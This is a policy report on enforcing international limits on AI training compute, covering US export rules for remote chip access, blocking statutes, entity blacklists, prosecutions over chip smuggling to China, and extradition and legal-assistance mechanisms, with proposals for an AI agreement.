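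A large amount means more than 12,000,000 TPP. One H100 counts for 15,840, so the limit is about 758 H100s. Since TPP measures the speed of the chips, not how long they are rented, a Chinese company could rent 750 H100s indefinitely without triggering the rule. Running at half speed, those chips would pass 10²⁴ FLOP, the limit in the draft by Scher and colleagues, in 31 days. In a year they would reach about 1.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, enough for the EU to presume that the model poses a systemic risk. The American threshold may slow China's largest projects, but an agreement with a cap as low as the draft's would need a much lower threshold.

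**Linked data centres.** An operator can't avoid the threshold by dividing a customer's chips between buildings, because BIS adds up the computing power of data centres that are networked to share resources, balance workloads and replicate data. If an operator provides 400 H100s in Malaysia and 400 in Indonesia, networked this way, the total is 12.7 million TPP and the rule applies. It is less clear whether the rule applies if a customer rents 400 from each of two unrelated operators and connects them itself. The operators might not know about each other, and methods for training across scattered machines are improving.

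**Later changes of use.** A Malaysian data centre might buy chips to serve local banks, then rent them to a Chinese AI developer two years later. The operator would then need an American licence, even if it had bought the chips second-hand and never dealt with an American company. American export law counts a change in an item's use or user within a foreign country as a transfer, so the rental counts as a transfer of the chips, and BIS doesn't have to treat the developer's login as an export. The usual exemption for foreign products with little American content does not apply.

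**Existing services.** Data centres that were already above the threshold when BIS published the rule have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence. Those that continue without one will "face future export restrictions". That threat should deter an operator that wants new chips every year, but have much less effect on one that plans to keep running the chips it has. BIS also suggests that some rentals were illegal even before the rule, a claim that Morrison Foerster considers contestable.

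**Recommender systems.** The rule exempts commercial recommender systems, the software that online shops and social media companies use to choose what each person sees. BIS considers them a smaller security threat. But the same chips can run a recommender by day and train a language model at night, and ByteDance, the Chinese company that created TikTok, develops both kinds of system. An operator that relies on the exemption therefore needs a way to check what its customer computes.

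A supplier needs a licence only if it has "knowledge" of the forbidden use at the time of the transaction. Under American export law, knowledge includes being aware that the use is highly probable, and a supplier can't escape the licence requirement by deliberately avoiding the facts. A supplier would have trouble claiming ignorance if it asked no questions when a three-month-old company in Singapore, with one director and money from Shenzhen, ordered 2,000 chips. The US Bureau of Industry and Security expects chip exporters and data centres to investigate who owns and controls their customers, including indirectly. A careful supplier deceived by a customer has probably committed no offence, although the data centre may need a licence once it learns the truth.

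The rule has a large gap because it covers only exports and transfers abroad. Chinese companies may still build data centres inside the United States and use them from China, as *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026) points out. The rule may also have a legal weakness. Gear Live, a technology site, reported a lawyer's view that the Commerce Department has traditionally regulated goods in transit, not access to them. In January 2026 the House of Representatives voted 369 to 22 for a bill that would give BIS explicit authority over remote access, but the Senate had not passed it by the summer. BIS relied on its existing powers under a 2018 statute, which also shields most export control decisions from ordinary review by the courts. That would make a challenge difficult, though the bill's supporters, by seeking explicit authority, have made it easier to argue that BIS lacked it.

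Companies reacted before BIS had punished anyone. By 4 December, according to reports collected by Nanos and colleagues, Nvidia had told its manufacturing partners to halt AI server shipments to four South-East Asian countries. Data centre operators with Chinese tenants were trying to sell their chips, and banks had put related loans on hold. Some of this is surely a reaction to another part of the rule, which requires a licence for chip exports to five countries even if the customer has no link to China. That part exempts American companies. It is too early to know whether Chinese developers have lost much computing or are just moving it.

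### Blocking statutes and rival controls

Other governments have resisted American export controls for decades. In 1982 the Reagan administration tried to stop European companies from supplying equipment based on American technology for a Soviet gas pipeline. The European Community protested that this broke international law. France ordered a local subsidiary of an American firm to deliver its compressors, and the United States then cut the subsidiary off from American goods. A Dutch court found no accepted ground for American jurisdiction, so it ordered another subsidiary to honour its contract. The administration withdrew the measures within five months.

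Some governments have since passed blocking statutes, which forbid companies to obey certain foreign laws. The EU statute dates from 1996 and covers a list of American sanctions laws, mainly on Cuba and Iran. It bars European companies from complying with these laws without the European Commission's permission, and lets them sue for losses the laws cause them. The list does not include the chip controls, so the statute doesn't stop a Dutch data centre from following the November rule.

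Blocking statutes have seldom outweighed companies' fear of losing American business. The EU updated its statute in 2018 to protect trade with Iran, but the French oil company Total and many others left Iran anyway. In 2021 the EU's highest court ruled on a case in which a German telecoms company had cancelled its contracts with an Iranian bank. It held that a judge could annul such a cancellation if the company had acted to comply with American sanctions, but must also consider whether annulment would cause the company disproportionate losses.

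China's rules are a greater threat to companies in the chip trade. Under rules issued in 2021, its commerce ministry can forbid compliance with a foreign law it considers unjustified, and Chinese companies can sue those that comply. In May 2025 BIS warned that using Huawei's AI chips anywhere in the world might break American export controls. The ministry replied that anyone who helped carry out the American measure might be breaking Chinese law. A Malaysian data centre that drops a Chinese customer to comply with American rules could therefore face a lawsuit in China. If it does a lot of business there, it may choose to keep the customer and face the American penalty instead.

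China is also building its own export controls. On 16 October 2026 it proposed controls on 23 AI technologies, including some that involve models, agents and computing clusters, as AsiaOne reported in *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry*. Companies would need a licence to deploy a restricted model abroad, but not to let foreigners use it through a website, an app or a programming interface. The draft exempts technology already public. ChinaTalk explained in *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) that exporters must register the listed technologies in advance until the final list takes effect. A Chinese developer that wanted to run a restricted model on 1,000 H100s in Malaysia might then need Beijing's permission for the model, and its data centre might need Washington's permission for the chips.

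Many governments also object in principle to one state enforcing its rules worldwide. The Malaysian operator has no vote in the United States, and Malaysia never agreed to the threshold. The United States also has a commercial motive, since American companies compete with the Chinese ones it restricts. Its licence requirement for the five countries exempts companies headquartered in the United States if they file monthly reports (Stan, 2026, *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres*). Other states could make the same claim. If American machines in a factory give the United States jurisdiction over its chips, the Dutch machines beside them should give the Netherlands jurisdiction too. In October 2025 China announced a similar rule for foreign products containing small amounts of its rare earths, but suspended it a month later.

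The best answer to these objections is that purely national rules would not contain the risk. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States alone stopped advancing its AI, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If China stopped too but nobody enforced the limit elsewhere, another developer would probably catch up within a couple of years. This is a good argument for applying the limit everywhere, but it doesn't justify letting one government write it. A treaty would at least rest on its parties' consent, although the council governing the agreement that Scher and colleagues propose would at first have only two members, the United States and China.

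### What an agreed jurisdiction clause could settle

The parties to an AI agreement could decide in advance whose law applies to whom, as treaties on other crimes already do. The OECD Anti-Bribery Convention requires each party to have jurisdiction over bribery committed even partly on its territory. If several parties have jurisdiction over the same bribe and one of them asks to consult, they must discuss which is best placed to prosecute.

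Consultation of this kind can work. In January 2020 the aircraft maker Airbus settled bribery charges with France, Britain and the United States for about €3.6 billion, of which France received more than half. American prosecutors accepted that their territorial claim was limited and that the other two countries had a stronger interest.

An AI agreement would need a stricter clause, because a training run can finish while diplomats are still consulting. It could require the country with the chips to halt a suspected run within hours of a credible request and preserve the logs. The country where the company is headquartered would then normally lead the prosecution. In Quillon's case, Corvia would switch off the chips, Belmora would question the engineer, and Arvenia would try the company and its managers. The other parties would accept the verdict and not punish anyone again for the same run.

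The clause should also protect companies that receive conflicting orders. If Corvia's order to preserve the model took priority until the trial ended, Quillon could follow it without breaking Arvenia's order to destroy the copies. The parties could promise not to use blocking statutes against orders made under the agreement, and to recognise each other's licences for data centres. A cloud provider with customers in forty countries would then have one set of rules for training runs.

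The clause could not bind countries outside the agreement, so the parties would still argue about how far they may regulate companies there. Two parties might also still disagree about which country a company is really managed from, especially if its founders moved the head office shortly before the run.

An agreement that capped training would not necessarily end unilateral controls. The November rule restricts Chinese companies because they are Chinese, whatever they train, and its purpose is to protect American security. A cap would not remove that motive, and the United States would probably insist on a national security exception. China would want one too.

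The hardest case is when a country has the right to act but doesn't. If Corvia did nothing for, say, 24 hours, the clause could pass the lead to another party, such as Arvenia. But Arvenia would gain only the right to prosecute, which it already had. It would still need Corvia's consent to switch off the chips running there.

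## How are firms and individuals blacklisted, and does it work?

If Corvia won't switch off Quillon's chips, Arvenia can still try to stop Quillon from getting more. Governments often do this by blacklisting a company or person, which means suppliers under their jurisdiction must refuse some or all business with the target. Blacklisting needs no trial, so it can be much faster than prosecution, but the target may have had no chance to answer the accusation.

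The most important blacklist for AI is the US Entity List, which covers foreign companies, research institutes and individuals. It is a unilateral control and doesn't enforce any AI treaty. The list began in 1997 with organisations linked to weapons of mass destruction. The Bureau of Industry and Security (2008) later widened the grounds for listing and gave listed parties an explicit right to ask for removal. Cadence's Chinese subsidiary evaded the list by using an alias for its customer.

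### How a name goes on the list and comes off

A committee of officials from the Commerce, State, Defense and Energy departments, sometimes joined by the Treasury, decides who goes on the list. Under the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Supplement No. 5 to Part 744*, any of these departments can propose a name. The committee votes within 30 days and decides by majority. A department that loses the vote can appeal to two higher bodies and then to the president.

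The committee can blacklist a company without proof of a crime. It needs "reasonable cause to believe, based on specific and articulable facts" (Federal Register, 2025), that the company has acted against American security or foreign policy interests, or poses a significant risk of doing so. American police need roughly as much evidence to stop someone briefly in the street. The company gets no warning, and the published reason is often only a sentence or two.

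Suppose BIS lists a robotics firm in Belmora. An American company then typically needs a licence to sell the firm anything subject to American export law, including ordinary laptops. So does a German dealer who resells American-made laptops. Most of the usual licence exceptions no longer apply. BIS often reviews applications under a "presumption of denial", so the supplier has to give a good reason for approval. If the laptops were already on their way when the listing took effect, the supplier normally has about a month to deliver them.

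The robotics firm can ask in writing to come off the list, but removal takes a unanimous vote, so a single department can keep it listed unless a higher body or the president overrules that department. The firm has no further appeal inside the government and little chance in court. In 2022 a federal appeals court refused to suspend the listing of a textile maker, Changji Esquel. Congress had exempted such decisions from ordinary review, so the company had to show that the Commerce Department had plainly exceeded its powers.

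Diplomacy and commercial importance can help an organisation get off a blacklist. In January 2025 the committee removed three Indian nuclear organisations to support energy cooperation with India. Later that year BIS let the Chinese business of Arrow Electronics, an American distributor, resume normal trading ten days after Arrow took action over its listing, according to Caixin's *美国暂停50%股权穿透监管规则一年 一家中国实体移出“实体清单”* (2025).

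### Other lists

The Entity List restricts only what a listed company can obtain. Americans may still buy from the company, lend to it and own its shares. Several other lists have different effects.

| List | Who runs it | Effect on a listed company |
|---|---|---|
| Specially Designated Nationals List | US Treasury | Americans must freeze its assets and stop nearly all dealings with it |
| Unverified List | US Commerce Department | Officials could not confirm that it is a genuine buyer, so suppliers lose licence exceptions and must get a signed statement from it |
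| Chinese Military Companies List | The Pentagon | It loses access to Pentagon contracts |
| Unreliable Entity List | A group led by China's commerce ministry | China can ban it from trading with or investing in China, and can bar its staff from entering |
| Export control list | China's commerce ministry | Exporters may not supply it with Chinese goods that have military uses |

Under a policy that BIS announced in 2022, a company can move from the Unverified List to the Entity List through no fault of its own if its government blocks an inspection for about four months in total. The policy puts pressure on the government by threatening its companies.

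China can put a foreign company on its Unreliable Entity List for harming Chinese security, or for cutting off Chinese customers on grounds that Beijing considers discriminatory. A supplier that complies with an American blacklist could therefore end up on the Chinese list. In October 2025 China added TechInsights, a Canadian firm that analyzes chips by taking them apart. TechInsights had found components made by TSMC in Huawei's AI processors.

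The United States and China also list companies to retaliate and to gain leverage in negotiations. In June 2026 the Pentagon updated its list to 188 companies, including Alibaba and Baidu (Jamison's *War Department Adds 188 Entities to Chinese Military Companies List* (2026)). Two weeks later China barred exports of goods with military uses to ten American entities, and a spokesperson said this was a response (Xinhua's *China adds 10 U.S. entities to export control list* (2026)).

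### Zhipu, Inspur and Megaspeed

BIS listed Zhipu, one of China's leading developers of language models, on 16 January 2025 along with nine related companies. Its published reason was that the companies advance China's military modernisation by developing and integrating advanced AI research, but it gave no example.

In March 2025 the US Bureau of Industry and Security added the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, a research institute, to its Entity List for developing large models and chips for defence purposes. It also added six subsidiaries of Inspur, a cloud and server company, for helping to develop supercomputers for military use, according to the bureau's *Additions to the Entity List* (2025). Unlike Zhipu's entries, these carry a footnote that extends the licence requirement to some goods made abroad with American technology.

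BIS then listed nobody between October 2025 and mid-June 2026, the longest gap in more than a decade, according to an analyst quoted in Sputnik's *美国暂缓将DeepSeek及百余家公司列入贸易黑名单* (2026), which relays a Reuters report. The committee had already approved more than 100 companies, including the AI developer DeepSeek and the memory-chip maker CXMT. The administration held back because it feared a dispute with Beijing, according to Stan's *US holds off blacklisting DeepSeek and 100-plus Chinese firms* (2026). A listing has no effect until BIS publishes it, so officials could keep these from taking effect just by delaying publication.

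On 23 November 2026 BIS filed a rule adding the Singaporean company Megaspeed and six other firms in Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand to the Entity List. Bot Mutiny's *Megaspeed Added to U.S. Entity List by Commerce* (2026) notes that BIS cited a "significant risk" that the firms would divert advanced chips, but did not claim any diversion had occurred. One of the seven, Apex Enterprise Solutions, is a subsidiary of Alibaba (*U.S. Adds Alibaba-Linked Firm and Megaspeed Entities to Export Blacklist* (2026)). Alibaba says Apex never diverted restricted chips, and Megaspeed denies wrongdoing.

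BIS was late to list Megaspeed. The Commerce Department had opened its investigation in 2024, and Nvidia had stopped selling to the company in June 2025, 17 months before the listing. By then the case had become a political scandal, and a senator had proposed a bill to force a decision within 30 days.

The listing's reach is also unclear. Chris McGuire, a former White House official, pointed out that the entries lack the footnote on foreign-made goods (Pereira, *Megaspeed hit with US trade ban*). BIS replied that exporting advanced AI chips to Megaspeed is now illegal wherever the chips are made, because other rules already cover them.

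### Affiliates and the 50 per cent rule

Inspur's parent company had been on the list for two years before BIS added the six subsidiaries, some of which had helped the parent get around its listing, according to Tom's Hardware's *US expands China trade blacklist, closes subsidiary loopholes*. They could do this because a listing normally covers only the company named, so a supplier may sell to a legally separate subsidiary unless it knows the goods are meant for the parent.

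BIS tried to close this gap in September 2025 with its affiliates rule. The rule automatically extends a listing to any company at least 50 per cent owned, directly or indirectly, by listed companies. If the owners face different restrictions, the strictest apply.

Suppose two blacklisted companies, Ostrel and Vantor, own 30 and 20 per cent of a data centre operator, Pell Cloud. The rule would cover Pell Cloud because their shares add up to 50 per cent. If Pell Cloud owned half of another company, Pell Data, the rule would cover that too, although Ostrel and Vantor's combined economic stake in it would be only 25 per cent. But if Vantor sold 1 per cent of Pell Cloud to a friendly investor, the total would fall to 49 per cent and the rule would cover neither Pell Cloud nor Pell Data. A supplier that knew about the 49 per cent stake would still have to look into who controlled its customer.

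The rule was in force for only about six weeks. BIS suspended it for a year from 10 November 2025 as part of a trade truce with China, and has since extended the suspension to 10 January 2027 (Bureau of Industry and Security, *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates*, 2026). Until then, a supplier can treat a separate subsidiary as unlisted even if Ostrel owns all of it.

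China extended its own concessions for the same two months, continuing to suspend its export ban on 16 American entities (Xinhua's *China extends suspension of export controls on 16 U.S. entities* (2026)) and its measures against 11 on the Unreliable Entity List (Global Times' *China extends suspension of measures on 11 US entities for two months* (2026)). All of these restrictions could return in January.

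The suspension matters less for advanced AI chips than for other goods, since suppliers already need a licence to send such chips to any company whose ultimate parent is in China. Because the rule tests ownership, it also wouldn't catch a new company that people from a listed firm run but the firm doesn't own. For example, BIS listed the Chinese server maker Sugon in 2019. According to the *New York Times*, former Sugon executives founded another server maker, Nettrix, about six months later. BIS didn't list Nettrix until March 2025. To counter shell companies, BIS has also listed some Hong Kong addresses since 2024, so suppliers need a licence to deal with anyone using them.

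### What happened to the listed companies

Zhipu immediately said the listing would not have much effect on its business (Yicai Global, *China's Zhipu AI Says Being on US Trade Blacklist Won't Have Big Business Impact*). Any company in its position would have reason to say so, and MLex's *Addition of China's Zhipu to US entity list to hit international cooperation* (2025) predicted that the listing would hurt business confidence and work with foreign partners. But Zhipu's record since then mostly supports its claim. In March 2025 it raised more than 1 billion yuan (about $140 million), partly from state funds in Hangzhou. It kept releasing models, and by late 2025 the American chipmaker Cerebras was offering one of them to its customers, which the Entity List allows. In January 2026 Zhipu sold shares in Hong Kong for about $560 million.

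The listing's effect on Zhipu's access to chips is harder to judge. In January 2026 Zhipu released an image model it had trained entirely on Huawei chips, and the same month it rationed subscriptions to its coding service because it was short of computing capacity. The listing may have contributed to the shortage, but the United States had restricted exports of advanced chips to every Chinese developer since 2022, so Zhipu would probably have had trouble getting Nvidia's best chips anyway.

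Inspur's main server subsidiary did even better at first. Its revenue in the first half of 2025 was about 90 per cent higher than a year earlier, although BIS had listed it in March. Chinese demand for AI servers was booming, and the company may have stockpiled parts.

A listing can do serious damage when combined with other measures, as it was for Huawei. BIS listed the company in May 2019, yet its revenue grew by 19 per cent that year and by about 4 per cent in 2020. Revenue then fell by 29 per cent in 2021, after wider controls introduced in 2020 had cut Huawei off from TSMC. Part of the fall came from the sale of its Honor phone business, which Huawei said it was forced to sell by a shortage of parts. By 2024 Huawei had recovered most of the lost revenue and become China's main designer of AI chips.

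### Studies of listing

The economists Matteo Crosignani, Lina Han, Marco Macchiavelli and André Silva compared the American suppliers of Chinese companies that BIS had restricted with similar firms, before and after the restrictions. The suppliers' shares fell by about 2.5 per cent relative to what the market would predict, a combined loss of about $130 billion. Their profits, bank borrowing and employment also fell. Many also stopped dealing with other Chinese customers, including some that BIS had not listed, but the economists found no sign that the suppliers replaced the lost customers with new ones in the United States or friendly countries.

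This is good evidence that suppliers take listings seriously, but weaker evidence that listings work, because it doesn't show whether the Chinese companies found the same goods elsewhere. New tariffs and wider chip controls also often came around the same time as the listings, and share prices reflect investors' fears as well as suppliers' losses.

Asset freezes seem to hurt the companies they target. Daniel Ahn and Rodney Ludema compared Russian companies that the United States and the European Union sanctioned after the 2014 invasion of Ukraine with similar companies that were not sanctioned. The sanctioned firms lost more than half of their asset value and about a third of their employees relative to the others. Comparing firms in the same economy helps remove the effect of the falling oil price, but governments had picked the sanctioned firms for their ties to the state, so those firms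 may have differed from the rest in other ways. The study also found signs that Moscow protected the companies it considered strategic. A government would probably protect its leading AI developer too.

### The UN's Al-Qaida list and the case of Yassin Kadi

An AI agreement would need a list that many states run together. Since 2000, the UN Security Council has had one for people and organisations linked to Al-Qaida. Any UN member can propose a name, and a committee of the Council's fifteen members decides by consensus. Every country must then freeze the assets of anyone listed and refuse them entry.

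In October 2001 the UN Security Council's sanctions committee listed Yassin Kadi, a Saudi businessman, and the European Union froze his assets. Nobody gave him the evidence or a hearing. In 2008 the EU's highest court annulled the EU regulation as it applied to him. The court accepted that it could not review a Security Council decision, but held that it could review the regulation that put the decision into effect. It found that the regulation breached Kadi's rights to be heard, to effective court review and to property, and gave the EU three months to correct the breach.

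The EU sent Kadi a short summary of the reasons and listed him again. In July 2013 the court ruled for him a second time. It held that judges must check whether at least one of the reasons is specific enough and backed by evidence. A government may keep sensitive material from the person, but it must then show the judges enough to support the accusation. The EU had produced no evidence to counter Kadi's denials. The UN committee had already removed him from its list in October 2012, after almost eleven years.

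The Security Council created an independent Ombudsperson in December 2009, largely in response to the first judgment. A listed person can petition the Ombudsperson, who spends some months collecting information from governments, interviews the petitioner, and reports on whether there is still a reasonable and credible basis for the listing. Since 2011, a recommendation to remove a name has taken effect after 60 days unless all fifteen members reject it or one refers the case to the full Council. Neither happened in the office's first decade, and roughly two-thirds of the completed cases ended in removal. The Ombudsperson still depends on governments to share their secret evidence, and people on most other UN lists can't use the procedure.

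### A blacklist for an AI agreement

Courts in Europe and elsewhere could block an AI blacklist that gave companies no fair way to challenge it, so the agreement should include a fair process for challenges from the start.

The agreement's inspectors, as well as governments, should be able to propose names, and a proposal should take effect after, say, ten days unless the council votes against it. In the draft by Scher and colleagues, the council's two founding members are the United States and China. If both had to approve each name, neither country's leading developers would be likely to appear on the list, and it would fill up with companies from smaller countries. Publication should be automatic, so that no government can hold up an approved listing as the United States did with DeepSeek's.

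Longer listings could require stronger evidence, because a mistaken listing of a few weeks would delay Quillon's purchases, but one of two years could bankrupt it. Reasonable suspicion, for example because a cluster is missing from the register, might justify a 90-day listing. A longer listing should require at least one specific allegation that an independent reviewer has checked against the evidence.

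Advance notice would defeat the purpose of blacklisting, because the company would stockpile chips first. Huawei did this in 2020, when the United States gave the company's suppliers 120 days before the new controls took full effect. The EU court accepted in 2008 that a first listing can come without warning if the reasons follow soon after. Quillon should get the reasons within days.

Removal should follow the Ombudsperson's procedure rather than the American one, because if forty parties had to agree unanimously to remove a name, any one of them could keep a rival country's company on the list indefinitely. Listings should also expire after two years unless the council renews them on current evidence, whereas names on the Entity List stay until the committee removes them. The agreement could set out what Quillon must do to come off early, such as surrendering the forbidden model and admitting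 inspectors. Such terms would give a listed company more reason to cooperate.

Cloud providers would have to refuse service as well, or a listed company could rent the chips it can't buy. The American rule of November 2026 leaves a gap because, as Morrison Foerster explains, it depends on where the customer has its headquarters, not on whether the customer is on the Entity List. A listed company with a Singaporean parent might still be able to rent a large cluster. The agreement could forbid anyone to provide a listed developer with computing above the licensing threshold. Smaller amounts would still be allowed, so the developer could keep serving its existing customers.

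The case for involving banks is weaker. American banks may keep accounts for companies on the Entity List, though they may not knowingly finance an illegal export. A full asset freeze would hurt Quillon more, but it would also stop the company from paying staff who had nothing to do with the forbidden run, and courts would demand stronger evidence. Banks could instead block only payments for chips, data centres and cloud computing. If the parties wanted a full freeze for the worst cases, they would need exceptions for wages, rent and legal fees. The UN added similar exceptions for people on its list in 2002, after governments found that some of them could not legally buy food.

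## How are individuals and illicit buying networks prosecuted?

Blacklists work only if suppliers obey them. If Quillon can't buy chips openly, it can pay a broker to buy them through a company that isn't blacklisted, and Arvenia then has to find and convict the people involved. The best evidence of how such cases might go comes from American prosecutions over Nvidia chips sent to China. Those prosecutions enforce unilateral export controls, not a treaty, but investigators under an AI agreement that tracked chips would encounter the same kind of brokers and false papers.

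To convict someone of the main American export offence, prosecutors must prove that the goods needed a licence, that nobody had one, and that the defendant knew the sale was illegal. Knowledge is usually the hardest to prove, because a salesman can say he believed the customer's paperwork. False records help the prosecution, since someone who thinks a sale is legal has little reason to fake them. Prosecutors also tend to charge conspiracy, an agreement to commit a crime, which lets them prosecute a broker who never handled a server.

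### The Super Micro case

In March 2026 federal prosecutors in New York charged three people linked to Super Micro Computer, a Californian maker of AI servers: Yih-Shyan "Wally" Liaw, who co-founded the company and sat on its board; Ruei-Tsang "Steven" Chang, who ran its Taiwan office; and Ting-Wei "Willy" Sun, an outside broker. According to *How prosecutors allege Supermicro-linked employees and associates diverted AI servers to China* (2026), prosecutors filed the indictment on 17 March and the court unsealed it two days later.

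The U.S. Department of Justice's *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence* alleges that Liaw and Chang worked with brokers who had customers in China and arranged for a company in South-East Asia to order servers as if for its own use. The company allegedly had the servers repacked and sent on to China. It bought about $2.5 billion worth of servers in 2024 and 2025. The department gives a figure for the diverted servers only for late April to mid-May 2025, when it says at least $510 million worth went to China, though news reports often give the $2.5 billion total as the amount smuggled.

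In August 2025 Super Micro's compliance staff tried to check where the servers were and counted 2,107 of them, according to EconoTimes' *Five U.S. Cases Trace Alleged Routes for Nvidia Equipment to China* (2026). Prosecutors say that these were non-working replicas and that the real servers had already left. Commerce Department officials inspected a warehouse for the same purpose in December. Prosecutors allege that Sun helped prepare replicas there the day before, while security cameras recorded him, and then answered the officials' questions under a false identity.

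Inspectors under an AI agreement could be fooled in the same way if they only counted machines and checked serial numbers against a register. They should also switch on a random sample of the machines and run a computation on each.

Sun pleaded guilty on 8 October 2026, according to the court docket cited in *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers* (Freifeld, 2026). EconoTimes dates the plea agreement to 12 November. He admitted four counts, including conspiracies to violate export controls and to obstruct justice (*Contractor pleads guilty to diverting Nvidia chips from US to China*, China Economic Review, 2026). The export count alone carries up to 20 years in prison. Sun must give information and testimony if prosecutors ask, and he is under home detention until his sentencing in September 2027.

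Liaw has pleaded not guilty and left the board (Constantin, 2026, *Super Micro case 'fixer' pleads guilty to sending AI servers to China*). He is due in court in May 2027. Chang has not appeared in court, and prosecutors say he lives in Taiwan. They have not charged Super Micro and say its compliance staff were among the people deceived.

### Counting the other American cases

Published totals for these prosecutions differ. Dennis (2026), in *Prosecutors Map Nvidia's Smuggling Route to China*, counted 11 people in four cases involving about $974 million. EconoTimes counted 14 defendants in five cases. The defendant counts are consistent if the fifth case is the one against two people linked to ALX Solutions, a California company, and if EconoTimes also counted a Texas company that pleaded guilty alongside its owner.

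| Case | What prosecutors put a figure on | Charges and pleas |
|---|---|---|
| Super Micro, New York | $2.5 billion of servers bought, of which at least $510 million went to China in about three weeks | Three people charged in March 2026; one has pleaded guilty, one not guilty, and one is at large |
| Greg Lui, Los Angeles | More than $300 million of servers smuggled to China | One person charged in October 2026 |
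| Hao Global, Houston | $160 million of chips exported or nearly exported | The owner and his company pleaded guilty in October 2025; two other people charged |
| Janford Realtor, Tampa | 400 older A100 chips exported and $3.89 million received from China | Four people charged in November 2025 |
| ALX Solutions, Los Angeles | Tens of millions of dollars' worth of chips | Two people charged in August 2025 |

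Courts have since entered judgments in some of these cases, and one judge excluded key evidence, according to EconoTimes. The $974 million figure sums the first four cases, counting only the $510 million for Super Micro. It isn't a meaningful total because it combines servers that reached China, chips that agents stopped, and payments.

In these cases, a front company typically bought the hardware, the paperwork named a false user, and the goods went through South-East Asia. Prosecutors have charged Lui, for example, with three counts, alleging that he used false paperwork to move servers through third countries (U.S. Department of Justice's *California Man Arrested for Smuggling More Than $300 Million* (2026)). For most of this period, a sale to Malaysia or Singapore needed no licence, so a shipment could look legal when it left the United States, and investigators could detect the crime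 only by following the goods after they arrived.

### Taiwan's nine defendants

On 24 August 2026, prosecutors in the Taiwanese port of Keelung indicted nine people over 130 servers containing Nvidia's B300 chips. According to AP's *Taiwan charges 9 over illegal AI server exports to China* (2026), prosecutors say 74 of the servers reached China: 50 through Indonesia, 16 directly, and eight through Japan and Hong Kong. The other 56 never left Taiwan. If each server held the usual eight chips, the 74 in China could perform 10²⁴ FLOP, the limit in the draft by Scher and colleagues, in about two and a half weeks at half their peak speed.

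Anyone ordering more than a few of these servers must accept a site visit from the sellers' staff. Prosecutors allege that a manager at Nvidia's Taiwan branch told his superiors he had completed this check while knowing that the site lacked the power and network capacity for 130 servers. *搭載輝達晶片伺服器銷中獲利逾6億 台灣分公司經理等8人起訴* (王, 2026) puts the alleged profit at $21.2 million, or about $287,000 for each server that reached China.

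Taiwan did not treat sending AI chips to China without permission as a crime (Bloomberg, *Taiwan mulls curbs on AI chip exports to China*, June 2026). Prosecutors therefore charged eight of the nine defendants in a case over Nvidia servers bound for China with forging documents and breach of trust (roughly, betraying an employer or client). The ninth faces separate charges over money taken from a distributor (Stan, *Nine charged in Taiwan over 130 Nvidia B300 servers bound for China*, 2026). Prosecutors want the maximum of five years for four of the defendants, while the main American charge allows up to 20 years.

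These substitute charges worked because the defendants had allegedly deceived Nvidia and Super Micro. If the companies had approved the sales to China, prosecutors might have had little to charge. That would be a serious gap under an AI agreement, because an engineer who trains a forbidden model on her board's orders isn't deceiving her employer and may never sign a false document.

In October Taiwan's economy minister said the government would add AI servers and advanced chips to its list of controlled goods, which would make such shipments a crime. *Smuggling Nvidia Chips Into China Is About to Become a Crime in Taiwan* (Ehsan, 2026) reports that the change needs a legal amendment and that he gave no timetable. *Taiwan eyes US FDPR alignment to block AI transshipment* (Chuang, 2026) explains that Taiwan plans to match the American foreign direct product rule under a trade agreement with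 Washington. One country's unilateral control is thus spreading through bargaining. The new offence will not apply to the nine defendants, because their alleged sales came before it.

### Dual criminality and legal assistance

A gap in one country's law also obstructs prosecutors in others. Extradition is the formal surrender of a suspect to another country for trial. Most extradition treaties require dual criminality, which means the conduct must be a crime in both countries. Suppose Arvenian prosecutors want to try the engineer who trained Quillon's model from her home in Belmora, but Belmora has not yet passed its law on training runs. A Belmoran judge would have to refuse to extradite her for the run itself.

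Judges in extradition cases consider whether the suspect's conduct would be a crime in both countries, even if each country calls the offence something different, so prosecutors can sometimes describe the conduct as a crime that both countries recognise. In December 2018 Canada arrested Meng Wanzhou, the finance chief of Huawei, at the request of the United States. American prosecutors accused her of misleading the bank HSBC about Huawei's business in Iran. Her lawyers argued that the case was really about American sanctions, which Canada did not share. In May 2020 a judge in British Columbia ruled against her because lying to a bank in this way could be fraud in Canada too. Meng settled with the American prosecutors in September 2021, so Canada never had to decide whether to extradite her.

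This approach has the same weakness as Taiwan's charges, because it works only if someone was deceived. It also limits the later trial, because under the rule of specialty a country may usually try an extradited person only for the offences covered by the extradition. If Belmora handed over the engineer for forging a log, Arvenia could not then try her for the run.

Extradition can fail even when the dual criminality requirement is met. The United States has no extradition treaty with Taiwan, and Taiwanese law generally forbids surrendering Taiwan's own citizens, so Steven Chang would probably not be sent to New York even under the new offence. Germany and many other countries also restrict the extradition of their nationals.

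Prosecutors also need evidence from abroad, such as bank records and data centre logs. They normally request it through mutual legal assistance, in which one government asks another to obtain it. The process is slow. A review group appointed by President Obama reported in 2013 that the United States took about ten months on average to answer such requests. An operator could have deleted the logs of a three-week training run by then.

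The 2001 Budapest Convention on Cybercrime offers a partial remedy. Its parties keep a contact point open at all hours and can ask each other to preserve data immediately, before filing a full request. A party generally can't refuse to preserve data because the conduct isn't a crime under its own law, though it may reserve the right to do so for some offences. An AI agreement could copy these rules almost unchanged.

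### A duty to prosecute or extradite

Treaties on several international crimes close part of the gap by requiring countries to prosecute or extradite suspects. The 1970 Hague Convention on aircraft hijacking is the usual model. A party that finds a suspected hijacker on its territory and does not extradite him must submit the case to its prosecutors, "without exception whatsoever", even if the hijacking happened elsewhere. The prosecutors need not charge him, but they must decide whether to do so as they would for any serious crime under their own law.

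Such a clause can bring a suspect to trial, but it may take years, as it did with Hissène Habré, a former president of Chad. Habré lived in Senegal, and both Senegal and Belgium had joined the UN Convention against Torture, which contains a similar duty. Belgium requested his extradition in 2005. Senegal neither surrendered him nor tried him, and Belgium sued it before the International Court of Justice. In 2012 the Court held that Senegal had breached the convention and must submit the case for prosecution without further delay. Senegal and the African Union set up a special court in Dakar, which brought Habré to trial almost ten years after Belgium's request and sentenced him to life in prison in May 2016.

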